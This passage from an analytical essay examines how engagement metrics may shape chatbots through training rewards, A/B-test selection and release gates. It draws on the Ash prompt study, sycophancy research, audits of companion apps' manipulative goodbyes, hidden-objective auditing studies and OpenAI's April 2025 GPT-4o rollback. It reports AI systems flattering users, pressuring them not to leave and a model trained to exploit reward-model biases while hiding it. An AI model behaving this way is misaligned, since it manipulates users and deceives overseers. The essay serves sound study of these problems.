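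| B | 39.8% | 76 | the most helpful candidate with a return rate of at least 39.5% |
| C | 40.2% | 74 | the most helpful candidate with a return rate of at least 40.0% |
| D | 40.9% | 71 | the most helpful candidate with a return rate of at least 40.5%, or the highest return rate with a helpfulness score of at least 70 |
| E | 41.6% | 65 | the highest return rate |

The gate at 39.0% has no effect, because the company would have released A anyway. As the threshold rises, the released candidate becomes less helpful, and at 41.0% only E passes, so gating and selection give the same result. D could be released under a policy of choosing the most helpful candidate that meets a minimum return rate, or under a policy of choosing the candidate with the highest return rate that meets a minimum level of helpfulness. Someone who knew that the company had released D and had all the test results still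 could not tell which policy it had followed.

A gate that has little effect on one release can matter over many. If the company allows no fall in return rate and releases C, the next candidate has to reach 40.2%. The return rate will then tend to drift upwards even if nobody is trying to raise it, because the gate allows accidental rises but blocks falls. If the company instead allows a fall of up to half a point, ten releases could each lose 0.4 points, and the return rate would drop from 40% to 36% without any candidate failing.

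### How much pressure each role exerts

A release decision carries only a few bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Choosing one of N candidates conveys at most log₂N bits, which is about 2.3 bits for five candidates, or 23 bits over ten such releases. A pass/fail gate conveys at most one bit per candidate, and less if most candidates pass. The average is 0.47 bits per candidate if nine out of ten pass, and zero if they all pass.

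Training with a reward involves far more decisions than choosing which candidate to release. Suppose reinforcement learning scores a million responses, and each score contributes only a thousandth of a bit to the final model. That adds up to 1,000 bits, and it would take more than 400 releases, each chosen from five candidates, to contribute as much. The thousandth is invented, but the gap is so wide that its exact value hardly matters. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce intricate behaviour. Williams and colleagues, for example, used it to train a chatbot that encouraged harm only in the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it. A company choosing between candidates could release such a chatbot only if one of them already behaved that way.

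If the candidates' return rates follow a normal distribution, the best of five will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of fifty only about 2.2. The effect of selection can therefore depend more on how much the candidates differ than on how many there are.

The effects of selection also accumulate over releases. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, provide the clearest published example, from Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. They repeatedly rewrote the model's system prompt without changing its weights. In each of eight cycles, AI agents analysed recent conversations and wrote new prompts, clinical experts reviewed the prompts, and the team A/B tested up to three of them against the current one for about 48 hours. The team excluded any prompt that did worse on safety or sycophancy, then adopted the one with the largest rise in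 next-day return, or kept the current prompt if none had improved on it.

| Cycle | Main change in the adopted prompt | Measured change in next-day return | After correction for luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First prompt written by the agents | +5.91% | +1.63% |
| 2 | Slower pace in first sessions | +2.45% | +1.48% |
| 3 | None (old prompt kept) | – | 0 |
| 4 | Pacing, and a ban on jargon | +1.52% | +1.10% |
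| 5 | "Honest over agreeable" | +5.12% | +2.56% |
| 6 | Distinctive writing voice | +1.77% | +1.30% |
| 7 | More variety from turn to turn | +3.09% | +1.91% |
| 8 | "Active identity construction" | +6.53% | +2.53% |

The correction is for the winner's curse. The version with the best result in a test has usually been lucky as well as good, so its measured gain is too high on average. Zhu and colleagues adjusted each result like this:

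adjusted gain = μ + b × (measured gain − μ), where b = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here μ is the average effect of all 19 prompts tested (1.02%), τ is the estimated spread of their true effects (1.88%), and s is the standard error of the test. A noisier test has a smaller b, which moves the result closer to the average. In cycle 1, s was 5.00%, so b is 0.12 and a gain of 5.91% shrinks to 1.63%.

The measured gains compound to a total rise of 29.4%, and the adjusted gains to 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. Only two of the eight cycles produced a convincing result on their own. An investigator who saw only the scorecard from cycle 4, for example, might reasonably conclude that selecting on return rate had achieved nothing. The company kept no group on the original prompt throughout, so the total is less certain than it would be from a single long test.

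Choosing among at most four prompts conveyed no more than two bits per cycle, or 16 bits in all. That was enough because the agents had already searched the conversations for behaviours associated with users coming back, and had written prompts to encourage or prevent them. Much of the information about what retains users therefore entered when the agents wrote the prompts, before the A/B test, so a count of bits per release leaves it out.

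Staff who know which metric release decisions depend on can also try to improve it without training the chatbot on a reward for usage, as they did in two changes to Meta's character chatbots. Emoji use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12. When version 12 did badly on engagement, Nie and colleagues changed the annotators' guidelines and the mix of training data, and later versions used fewer emojis. For version 10, the team let the chatbot decide when to send a picture, and they name this feature as the main cause of a 2.1% gain in breadth, which measures how often users are active.

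Growth figures can also guide staff, though less precisely. The Information reported that ChatGPT's growth began to slow after the release of GPT-5, which some users found colder than GPT-4o, and that OpenAI's leaders told investors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had helped growth recover. Staff who hear this can reasonably guess that the next candidate model should have a warmer personality.

### Does A/B testing favour retention over help?

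In the forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, Daniel Paleka argues that A/B tests can make chatbots better at retaining users even if nobody intends it. Companies update their chatbots often (Paleka counted five announced updates affecting ChatGPT in October 2025), and an update meant to fix one behaviour can easily change others. To catch such problems, companies test updates on some users and release them more widely only if the metrics go up. Paleka thinks these metrics are mostly retention and engagement, which are easier to measure than helpfulness and more closely tied to revenue. Updates that happen to retain users are therefore kept. Paleka compares this to evolution, which preserves useful mutations, and to reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1, since the developer either keeps an update or discards it.

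Making a chatbot more helpful is one way to retain users, but it's difficult. Paleka suggests that a company could retain them more easily by having its chatbot recommend the company's own paid plan when a competitor offers the same feature free, or teach a student less in each session so that they have to come back.

The developers of Meta's characters and of Ash say openly that they judged versions by usage. It is reasonable to infer from common practice that OpenAI judges versions of ChatGPT this way too, since repeat visits are a standard recommended metric. But OpenAI has said only that it looks at usage alongside thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, and has not said how much each counts.

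Paleka's argument also does not distinguish selection from gating. A company that wants to prevent regressions needs only a gate. In the table of invented results, a gate at 39.5% allows the company to release B, which is more helpful than the current model but retains slightly fewer users. The evolutionary argument is much stronger for a company that requires return rate to rise, or that never allows it to fall.

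The results from Ash are mixed on what selection by return rate favours. The prompt labelled "Honest over agreeable" had the largest adjusted gain. By the end, the adopted prompt included rules against taking a conversation to a deeper emotional level than the user had, and against following "I don't want to talk about this" with another probing question. These rules seem likely to make the chatbot less clingy, yet users returned more. Sycophancy in the adopted prompts stayed between about 1.6% and 2.7% of messages.

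However, Ash had gates for safety and sycophancy. In cycle 4, the team excluded a prompt that encouraged shorter replies because 13.78% of its messages were sycophantic, compared with 2.72% for the current prompt. Its return rate was acceptable, so a company that looked only at return rate would have had no reason to exclude it. Ash therefore shows that a chatbot can gain in retention without becoming more sycophantic when somebody checks for sycophancy. This is a weaker finding than a general link between retention and honesty.

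It is also unclear whether the users who returned were better off. Zhu and colleagues chose return rate partly because symptoms of depression had improved more among Ash's more engaged users. But people who are getting better may be more willing to keep using the app, so that association may have the same flaw as the one between crashes and loyalty in Office 365. The researchers call return rate a convenient proxy and say that the outcomes they care about take too long to measure in a test.

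Selection also can't favour a difference too small for the test to detect. On Ash, the standard error of a typical test was 3.05%, well above the 1.88% spread in the prompts' true effects, so which prompts won depended heavily on chance. A test on 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users, split between two versions, would have about 4.5 million people per group, enough to detect a change of less than 0.1 percentage points in the share who return the next day. If OpenAI selects on return rate, it can favour behaviours whose effects would be too small for a small company to detect. Paleka's mechanism is therefore most plausible at the largest companies, though its direction still depends on which other checks a candidate has to pass.

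### The traces that selection and gates leave

When a company uses engagement metrics to choose between model versions or to decide whether to release one, the records are mostly in its experiment system and in what staff wrote to each other around the launch. Training rewards are recorded in datasets and configuration files.

The basic document is the experiment scorecard, which lists the versions, the dates, the group sizes, and each metric's change with its confidence interval. Teams compute so many metrics that finding return rate on a scorecard is almost no evidence that the team was trying to raise it. How the team labeled the metric is better evidence. In a system like Spotify's, the team has to enter return rate as either a success metric or a guardrail, and a guardrail comes with a numerical margin. A label recorded before the test is better evidence than one from a later summary,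 because staff who already know the results may describe whichever metric went up as the goal.

To prove that a written release gate ever changed anything, an investigator also needs a candidate that failed it, or a team's message about changing a candidate so that it would pass. Zhu and colleagues describe one such failure, the brevity prompt, and publish the rule that excluded it and the figures for the competing prompts.

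With enough rejected candidates, comparing them with the ones released can show which metrics influenced the choice. Suppose a company made 20 releases and tested five candidates for each. If return rate had nothing to do with the choice, the candidate with the highest return rate would be chosen about four times. If it was chosen 18 times, return rate, or something closely related to it, was almost certainly a factor. To separate the two, an investigator would look at releases where the metrics ranked the candidates differently, as they do for A and E in the table.

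Nie and colleagues count version 12 among the models they deployed at Meta, although its A/B test had shown a fall in depth, the average use among active users. So even at a company that judged every version by engagement, a poor result did not always prevent a release. The evidence that staff relied on could also be weak. Before the public launch, the same team ran small A/B tests on three early versions and took confidence from the fact that all the results showed increases, although some of the uncertainty intervals included zero.

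Launch memos can record the reasons for a decision, which a scorecard can't. OpenAI has published a short account of its reasons for launching its April 2025 update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the A/B results were good, and the company launched because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". The account doesn't specify whether those signals measured approval or usage, or whether the update had to improve them or only avoid making them worse. The scorecard and the messages about the launch decision would probably show both.

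Records of who overruled whom are valuable because a company can waive its own rules. Suppose a launch policy lists both a sycophancy check and a return-rate check as mandatory. If managers released several candidates that failed the sycophancy check but none that failed the return-rate check, only the return-rate check was mandatory in practice.

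## What a chatbot's behaviour reveals about its training objective

Companies keep most of their training and testing records private, so outsiders usually have only the chatbot's behaviour to go on. Rewarding a chatbot for replies or return visits could well lead it to flatter users and prolong conversations, but other causes could produce the same habits. Many outsiders argue from these habits that the developer must have trained the chatbot for engagement. The habits support that conclusion only to the extent that engagement training is more likely to produce them than the other causes are.

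### The likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if explanation 1 is true) / P(evidence if explanation 2 is true)

If the ratio is 1, the evidence is equally probable either way and shouldn't change anyone's mind. Otherwise, the ratio multiplies the odds that a person gave before seeing the evidence:

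odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

If two explanations seem equally likely, and new evidence is four times as likely under the first as under the second, the odds in favour of the first become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

Suppose a chatbot ends most of its replies with a question. The table lists four possible causes, each with a 25% chance at the start. For simplicity, suppose that only one of them is the actual cause. All the numbers are invented.

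| Cause | Chance of the habit if this is the cause | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement metric in the training reward | 0.8 | 25% | 27% |
| Ordinary training on human preferences | 0.6 | 25% | 20% |
| System prompt that encourages conversation | 0.9 | 25% | 30% |
| Choice between candidates by usage in A/B tests | 0.7 | 25% | 23% |

Because the starting probabilities are equal, each figure in the last column is the chance of the habit under that explanation divided by the sum of the four chances, 3.0. Observing the habit raises the probability of an engagement reward by less than two percentage points. The habit is 1.3 times as likely under an engagement reward as under preference training, but 0.9 times as likely as under a system prompt, so it slightly favours a system prompt over an engagement reward.

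The habit does show that something encouraged the questions. If a chatbot with none of these causes had a 10% chance of ending most replies with a question, the habit would be 8 times as likely with an engagement reward as with no cause at all. Observers can easily mistake this strong evidence of some cause for strong evidence of the cause they already suspect. Someone who starts out 70% sure of an engagement reward, and gives each of the other causes 10%, ends up 72% sure after seeing the habit.

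Critics often list several habits together, such as flattery, follow-up questions and professions of affection. Ten habits with a likelihood ratio of 1.3 each would multiply to about 14 only if they were independent under each explanation, and they probably aren't. Training a model to please annotators is likely to make it warmer, more agreeable and more flattering together, so once one of these habits is counted, the others add little evidence.

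### Testing for a system prompt

An observation helps more to distinguish the causes if it would be unlikely under most of them. Developers can often use a company's models without the system prompt that the company's own app uses. Suppose the chatbot stops asking questions when that prompt is absent. The chance of this might be 90% if the prompt caused the habit, and 5% if the habit came from training or from the choice of model. Combined with the figures in the table, this result would raise the probability that the system prompt is the cause to 89% and lower the probability that an engagement reward is the cause to 4%.

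In March 2026, ChatGPT users were complaining about replies that ended with clickbait-style teasers, and some blamed reinforcement learning. *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a personal blog post, reports a test run that month on OpenAI's GPT-5 models without a system prompt. The models were asked "How can I rake my yard?", a question known to bring out the habit, 450 times, and none of the answers contained a teaser. If the models produced teasers 1% of the time, the chance of seeing none in 450 answers would be about 1%. Another 864 runs on varied questions, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, also produced none, after the author overruled an automated judge on three answers.

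The timing also fits a change to the prompt. The teasers seemed to appear in several models on the ChatGPT website at once, and the author could reproduce them on 16 March but not on 17 March. Editing a prompt overnight is much easier than retraining several models. TechRadar reported that OpenAI was taking steps to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", though its headline doesn't identify the source of the phrasing. The author acknowledges that reinforcement learning may have made the models prone to teasers, and that the prompt may only have triggered them. OpenAI may also have chosen the prompt because it raised usage, as the makers of Ash chose theirs by whether users returned the next day.

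The same tests found a milder habit. Even without a system prompt, models offered to do extra, related work in 6% of answers from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, 19% from GPT-5.3-Chat and 71% from GPT-5.4 mini. These offers must come from the models themselves, but the tests can't show whether the developers rewarded answers that got users to reply, rewarded answers that annotators found thorough, or picked a candidate model that happened to make many offers.

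### Flattery from ordinary preference data

Sycophancy has a well-studied explanation that involves no usage data. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues showed that several AI assistants were consistently sycophantic, then looked for the cause in the human preferences that such assistants learn from. They used a public Anthropic dataset in which people had picked the more helpful of two responses. They recorded 23 features of the responses in each pair, such as truthfulness and whether a response matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to predict which response people had picked. Other things being equal, people somewhat favoured responses that matched the user's beliefs, and they also favoured truthful ones.

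A newer study from Meta suggests that the effect is weaker and less consistent than this finding might imply. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreeing with users is often correct because users are often right. They had a language model grade how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The grader matched the majority of human labels on 92% of a test sample. They then applied the grader to three sets of human preferences.

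| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred response agreed less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers acting as users) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena (votes by real users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. For false claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A company's preference data may therefore encourage or discourage sycophancy, depending on whom the company asks and what it asks them to judge.

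A small gap in the data can still become a strong habit in the chatbot. As described earlier, reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The model that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty is:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π₀(y|x) is the starting model's probability of giving response y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the trained model's probability, R is the total reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

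In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable response won by 35.5 to 24.9 when the two differed. Under the Bradley-Terry model, those odds imply a reward difference of ln(35.5/24.9), or about 0.35. With a β of 0.1, training to the optimum would multiply the odds of an agreeable response by e^3.5, or about 33. A model that agreed with users half the time would then agree 97% of the time. Real training seldom reaches the optimum, and other rewards discourage agreement, so the 97% figure is an illustration of the mechanism rather than a forecast.

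Researchers don't yet know how much of the sycophancy in real chatbots arises this way. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mostly observational. It is often unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or both are responsible.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested two other sources of sycophancy. One was the written instructions for an automated judge, a language model that scores responses during training. The team picked values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge reward agreement. They trained a small model once with instructions that emphasised these values and once with instructions that suppressed them. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the instructions emphasised the values. When the team picked values at random, emphasising them sometimes increased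 inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

The other source, personalization, had the largest effect. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points, without any training. A chatbot that stores facts about its users could therefore become more flattering to regular users even if no one trained it to retain them.

None of these causes of sycophancy requires the company to measure usage. Sycophancy is therefore poor evidence of an engagement reward, though such a reward might also produce it.

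### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

Pleading with a user not to leave looks like much better evidence of training for engagement, because it has no obvious value to the user and comes just as usage is about to stop. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six companion apps respond when users say goodbye.

The researchers had GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye with a line such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two of them checked each reply for emotional manipulation. They counted six tactics: telling users they were leaving too soon, hinting at something they would miss, implying that the chatbot would suffer, pressing for an answer, ignoring the goodbye, and restraining the user, for instance by grabbing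 their arm in role-play.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps. Adding Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers the average to 31.2%.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. In their experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4, said goodbye, and received one of six replies at random. After a neutral goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent another 0.23 messages. When the chatbot replied "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four tactics drew between 0.9 and 1.6 messages.

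People stayed out of curiosity or to object, not for enjoyment. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three-quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people said how they would feel about an app that sent each reply. Replies in which the chatbot tried to restrain the user or claimed to be suffering made them much more inclined to quit the app, but the hint about one more thing, which had kept people longest, did not.

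These experiments show that manipulative goodbyes increase usage, at least for a few minutes. A reward for user replies would therefore score them highly, and an A/B test that counted messages would favour them. But the experiments don't show why the commercial apps send these messages. De Freitas and colleagues leave this open and name model optimization, developers' prompts and side effects of fine-tuning as possible causes.

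The way these apps work makes the alternatives plausible. The researchers talked to popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai. A character described as a possessive lover may object to a goodbye because of that description. A model fine-tuned on novels, as Chai's was in 2023, may have learned dramatic partings from them.

Chai's app was already choosing responses by predicted engagement in 2023, yet in the 2025 audit it had the lowest rate of manipulative replies to goodbyes among the five apps that gave any. Chai may have changed its system in between, and five apps are too few to establish a pattern. Still, anyone judging the apps by those replies would have ranked Chai among the least likely to be optimized for engagement.

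The contrast with Flourish is hard to interpret for a similar reason. De Freitas and colleagues take it as support for the idea that Flourish behaves differently because it is meant to improve wellness rather than retain users. Flourish shows that a companion app can avoid manipulative goodbyes, but it may also differ from the others in its model, its prompts and the characters it offers.

Goodbyes are more useful for telling one reward from another. Training on heart reactions made Meta's assistant say goodbye more often, while a reward for replies should make a chatbot say it less often. If a chatbot tries to keep users from leaving, that is therefore fairly good evidence that it wasn't trained on an approval signal like heart reactions. But it barely helps show whether the chatbot was rewarded for replies or just given a possessive character description.

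### Many rewards, one behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward from the behaviour of a person or system that pursues it. In a founding paper from 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described all the rewards that fit a given behaviour. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (2019), they noted that many of these rewards are degenerate, meaning they fit the behaviour without explaining it. *Inverse Optimization* (2021) gives the simplest case, a reward of zero for everything. This reward fits any observed behaviour because every behaviour earns the maximum under it.

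Less trivial rewards have the same problem. *Inverse Optimization* also describes a change to the reward that never affects which behaviour is best:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the situation before an action, s′ is the situation after it, γ is the discount applied to future rewards, and Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each situation. The added terms add a bonus for entering a situation and subtract it on leaving, so they cancel out over time. Since there are infinitely many choices of Φ, infinitely many rewards lead to the same best behaviour.

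More observations don't necessarily identify the reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed that several rewards often fit the data equally well, even when the data is unlimited. They analysed several kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) includes a numerical example in which the algorithm was given perfect information about the best behaviour and the workings of the environment, but found a wrong reward that reproduced the behaviour almost exactly.

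A small example shows what this means for chatbots. Two companies start from the same model and train it with the formula above, using a β of 0.1. Company A rewards the predicted chance that the user replies. Company B has never looked at usage and rewards the score that annotators would give. For one prompt, the possible responses and their rewards are:

| Response | Starting probability | Company A's reward | Company B's reward | Probability after training, at either company |
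|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 60% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 12% |
| Answer and a question | 30% | 0.4 | 0.7 | 46% |
| Flattery, answer and a question | 10% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 42% |

Company B's rewards are all 0.3 higher than Company A's. Z(x) cancels any amount added equally to every response's reward, so the two chatbots behave identically on this prompt. If they did so on every prompt, no number of conversations could show which company had trained on usage.

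Real rewards won't favour the same responses on every prompt, so an investigator can look for prompts where two rewards should favour different ones, such as a goodbye, or a question with a short, complete answer that leaves the user nothing to add. But the investigator has to know what each company's reward would favour on those prompts, and companies usually combine several rewards. A chatbot that politely lets people leave may still have been trained with a reward for replies, alongside a larger one for politeness.

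Researchers have tried to reconstruct the rewards used to train language models. *Learning from Failures* (2025) notes that several rewards can typically explain the same behaviour, and proposes to reduce this ambiguity by concentrating on the cases that a reconstructed reward gets wrong. *IR³* (2026) trains a new reward model to distinguish a model's responses from those of the same model before reinforcement learning. The paper acknowledges that different rewards could still explain the same model. The method also needs responses from the earlier model, which companies such as OpenAI don't normally release.

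Even a perfect reconstruction would recover only the score for each response. A company can get the same scores from user logs or from annotators, so the reconstruction would not show which source it used.

### Audits that found planted objectives

These results show that there are limits to what anyone can learn from behaviour alone. Auditors who could also examine a model's training data or internal workings have done better, at least on models that researchers had deliberately altered.

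In 2025 Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a study in which four teams of researchers tried to discover a language model's secret objective. That objective, which explained the model's odd habits, was to get high scores from reward models. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) explains how the developers gave the model this objective. The developers first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate, and then trained it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so.

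Three of the four teams found the objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, attributes their success largely to samples of the training data. The team without access to that data failed. Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine the activity inside a model as it processes text. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and a system that pooled many agents' findings succeeded 42%, according to *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*. Those rates may be too high, because the researchers also used this task to develop the agents.

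Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that translates a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) into ordinary language. Researchers train one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. They judge the description by how accurate the reconstruction is. On a version of the same task, auditors using this tool without access to the training data found the hidden motivation in only 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% with other interpretability tools. Anthropic also warns that the descriptions can be false.

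| Auditor | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three human teams, 2025 | Model and samples of its training data | All found the objective |
| One human team, 2025 | Model, but no training data | Failed |
| AI agent, 2025 | Chat, interpretability tools and training data | 13%, or 42% with pooled findings |
| Auditor with the translation tool, 2026 | Activations, but no training data | 12–15% |
| Auditor without the translation tool, 2026 | Other interpretability tools, but no training data | Under 3% |

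Another method scores higher on an easier task. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on to a model's weights that makes the model describe habits it has learned. They tested it on 56 models from Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. An AI investigator with the add-on identified the behaviour 59% of the time, counting a success if any of its ten guesses was right. The best tool in *AuditBench*, which needs no access to activations, did almost as well, at 58%. Some of the planted behaviours may also be weak, since *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the models and found that only seven clearly showed their documented behaviour.

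Two of the planted behaviours in *AuditBench* closely resemble what critics complain about. One model always flatters the user, and another tries to make the user emotionally attached to it. The investigator reliably identified both behaviours just by chatting with the models. But Sheshadri and colleagues had produced them using example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, without any engagement data. Someone who met the second model in an app would very probably conclude that its developer had trained it for engagement.

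Shenoy and colleagues found the same gap between behaviour and objective when they tested their add-on on the open replication of Anthropic's model. The add-on brought out 16 of the 52 biases, compared with two for the unmodified model. The model never stated in its answers that it was trying to please reward models.

An engagement reward would probably be harder to find than any of these planted objectives. Anthropic's researchers trained their model on documents describing what reward models favour, whereas a chatbot trained on predicted replies gets only scores. It may learn to ask questions without representing the fact that questions keep people talking. An auditor who read its activations perfectly could then find the habit of asking questions but not the reason for it.

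Outsiders can't attempt such an audit on most commercial chatbots. Apart from a few assessors whom companies have given access, people who study ChatGPT can send it prompts and read its answers, but they can't see its weights, activations or training data. Some developers publish their models' weights, so outsiders can use the 2026 tools on those models. But they rarely publish the user logs or the reward models, which would show directly whether usage was part of the reward.

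## What company statements and press reports show about the April 2025 GPT-4o update

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the chatbot praised almost anything. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI admits to more serious faults, including fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Staff rewrote the system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

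OpenAI has since publicly explained how it trained and tested the update, and two newspapers have reported what employees said about it. Outsiders can therefore check each of the three possible roles of engagement metrics against several accounts of the release.

### What OpenAI rewarded in training

Within days, OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company blamed itself for having "focused too much on short-term feedback", and the only feedback it named was thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. On 2 May, in the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI added that the update had introduced "an additional reward signal" based on those ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check.

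A new reward can have this effect even if nobody changes the old one and no usage data is involved. As with the two answers about phone plans, a large enough weight on the new signal changes which response training reinforces.

OpenAI's two posts differ on whether the thumbs ratings were new. In April the company described them as a regular part of how it teaches its models, but in May it called them an addition. Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote in a blog post about the second post that he was surprised OpenAI seemed to be using the ratings in this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. Both descriptions could be accurate if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in a more limited way, perhaps to pick fine-tuning examples, as Meta did for its AI characters.

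OpenAI also called its explanation an "early assessment" and didn't blame the ratings alone. The update included changes to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler explanation from employees, who said that teams reviewed the parts of the update and found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said much the same on a podcast that OpenAI (2025) released in July. He said the company trains the model to respond in ways that would "elicit more thumbs up", which can make it sycophantic if the signals are "balanced incorrectly". Chen oversees this work and was speaking on the record, so his statement is some of the best public evidence of what the reward contained.

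*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), reported a second kind of user feedback in December 2025. People involved in training the models told the reporters that ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on which ones users preferred. According to the passage that ziyunli reproduces on a personal website, staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

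LUPO is a form of approval feedback and doesn't measure whether users return. Each comparison records a prompt, two responses and the user's choice, which is the kind of data the Bradley-Terry formula needs. If someone chooses a response and never opens ChatGPT again, the record looks the same as one from a loyal user who made the same choice. The phrase "user signals", which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman used in a memo to staff, could cover both approval and return data, but the Journal's description of LUPO covers only approval.

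Training on approval may still have raised usage. Schechner and colleagues report that early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but that the model did very well with users. Engineers therefore kept using the signals for later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe. A later Journal report, relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* (February 2026), says GPT-4o helped produce big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. This growth is poor evidence that OpenAI rewarded return visits, because a reward for liked answers can produce it by itself if people return to a chatbot whose answers they like.

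The thumbs ratings also leave part of the sycophancy unexplained. The version that OpenAI restored, a March update known internally as GG, was sycophantic too, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had the problem. If OpenAI first added the thumbs reward in April, it can't have caused GG's behaviour. LUPO could have, since engineers used it for successive updates. Preferences collected from paid annotators could also have caused it, as could a habit of choosing versions that people used more. Nobody has published enough about GG's training to distinguish between these explanations.

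### The promise to weight long-term satisfaction

In the April post, OpenAI wrote that it was revising how it collects and uses feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This could mean that it planned to put an engagement metric into training, but OpenAI didn't define "long-term user satisfaction" or say how it would measure it.

The most natural reading is delayed approval, where OpenAI could ask people a week later whether the advice they received had turned out well, and reward the kinds of answers that still looked good. "Satisfaction" normally refers to an opinion, and the feedback discussed elsewhere in the post consists of ratings. The August post *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* slightly supports this reading. In it, OpenAI says that it "changed how we use feedback" and is getting better at measuring long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer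 in the moment".

However, OpenAI could also infer satisfaction from return visits, which it already records for everyone, whereas few people answer surveys. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, made this inference on the July podcast. He called long-term retention "a sign of value" and said of a user who comes back three months later, "that clearly means we did something right". If the team measured satisfaction this way and weighted it heavily in the reward, OpenAI would be training on return rate, which its critics accuse it of doing.

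There are practical reasons to doubt that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on long-term satisfaction. Return visits happen well after a response and are a noisy measure of its quality, and OpenAI was updating the model about every ten weeks. The company could more easily use long-term satisfaction to compare finished candidates in longer A/B tests. If so, its promise is about how it selects models, not how it trains them.

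The May post doesn't repeat the promise. The improvements it plans are mostly better tests, stricter launch approval, a trial phase for volunteers and fuller release notes. It is therefore unknown whether OpenAI kept the promise, and with which measure. If OpenAI did add return visits to the reward, it may have done so after the April update, to help fix the problems that update caused. An investigator who requested only the training records for the withdrawn version would miss that change.

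### How HH won the A/B test

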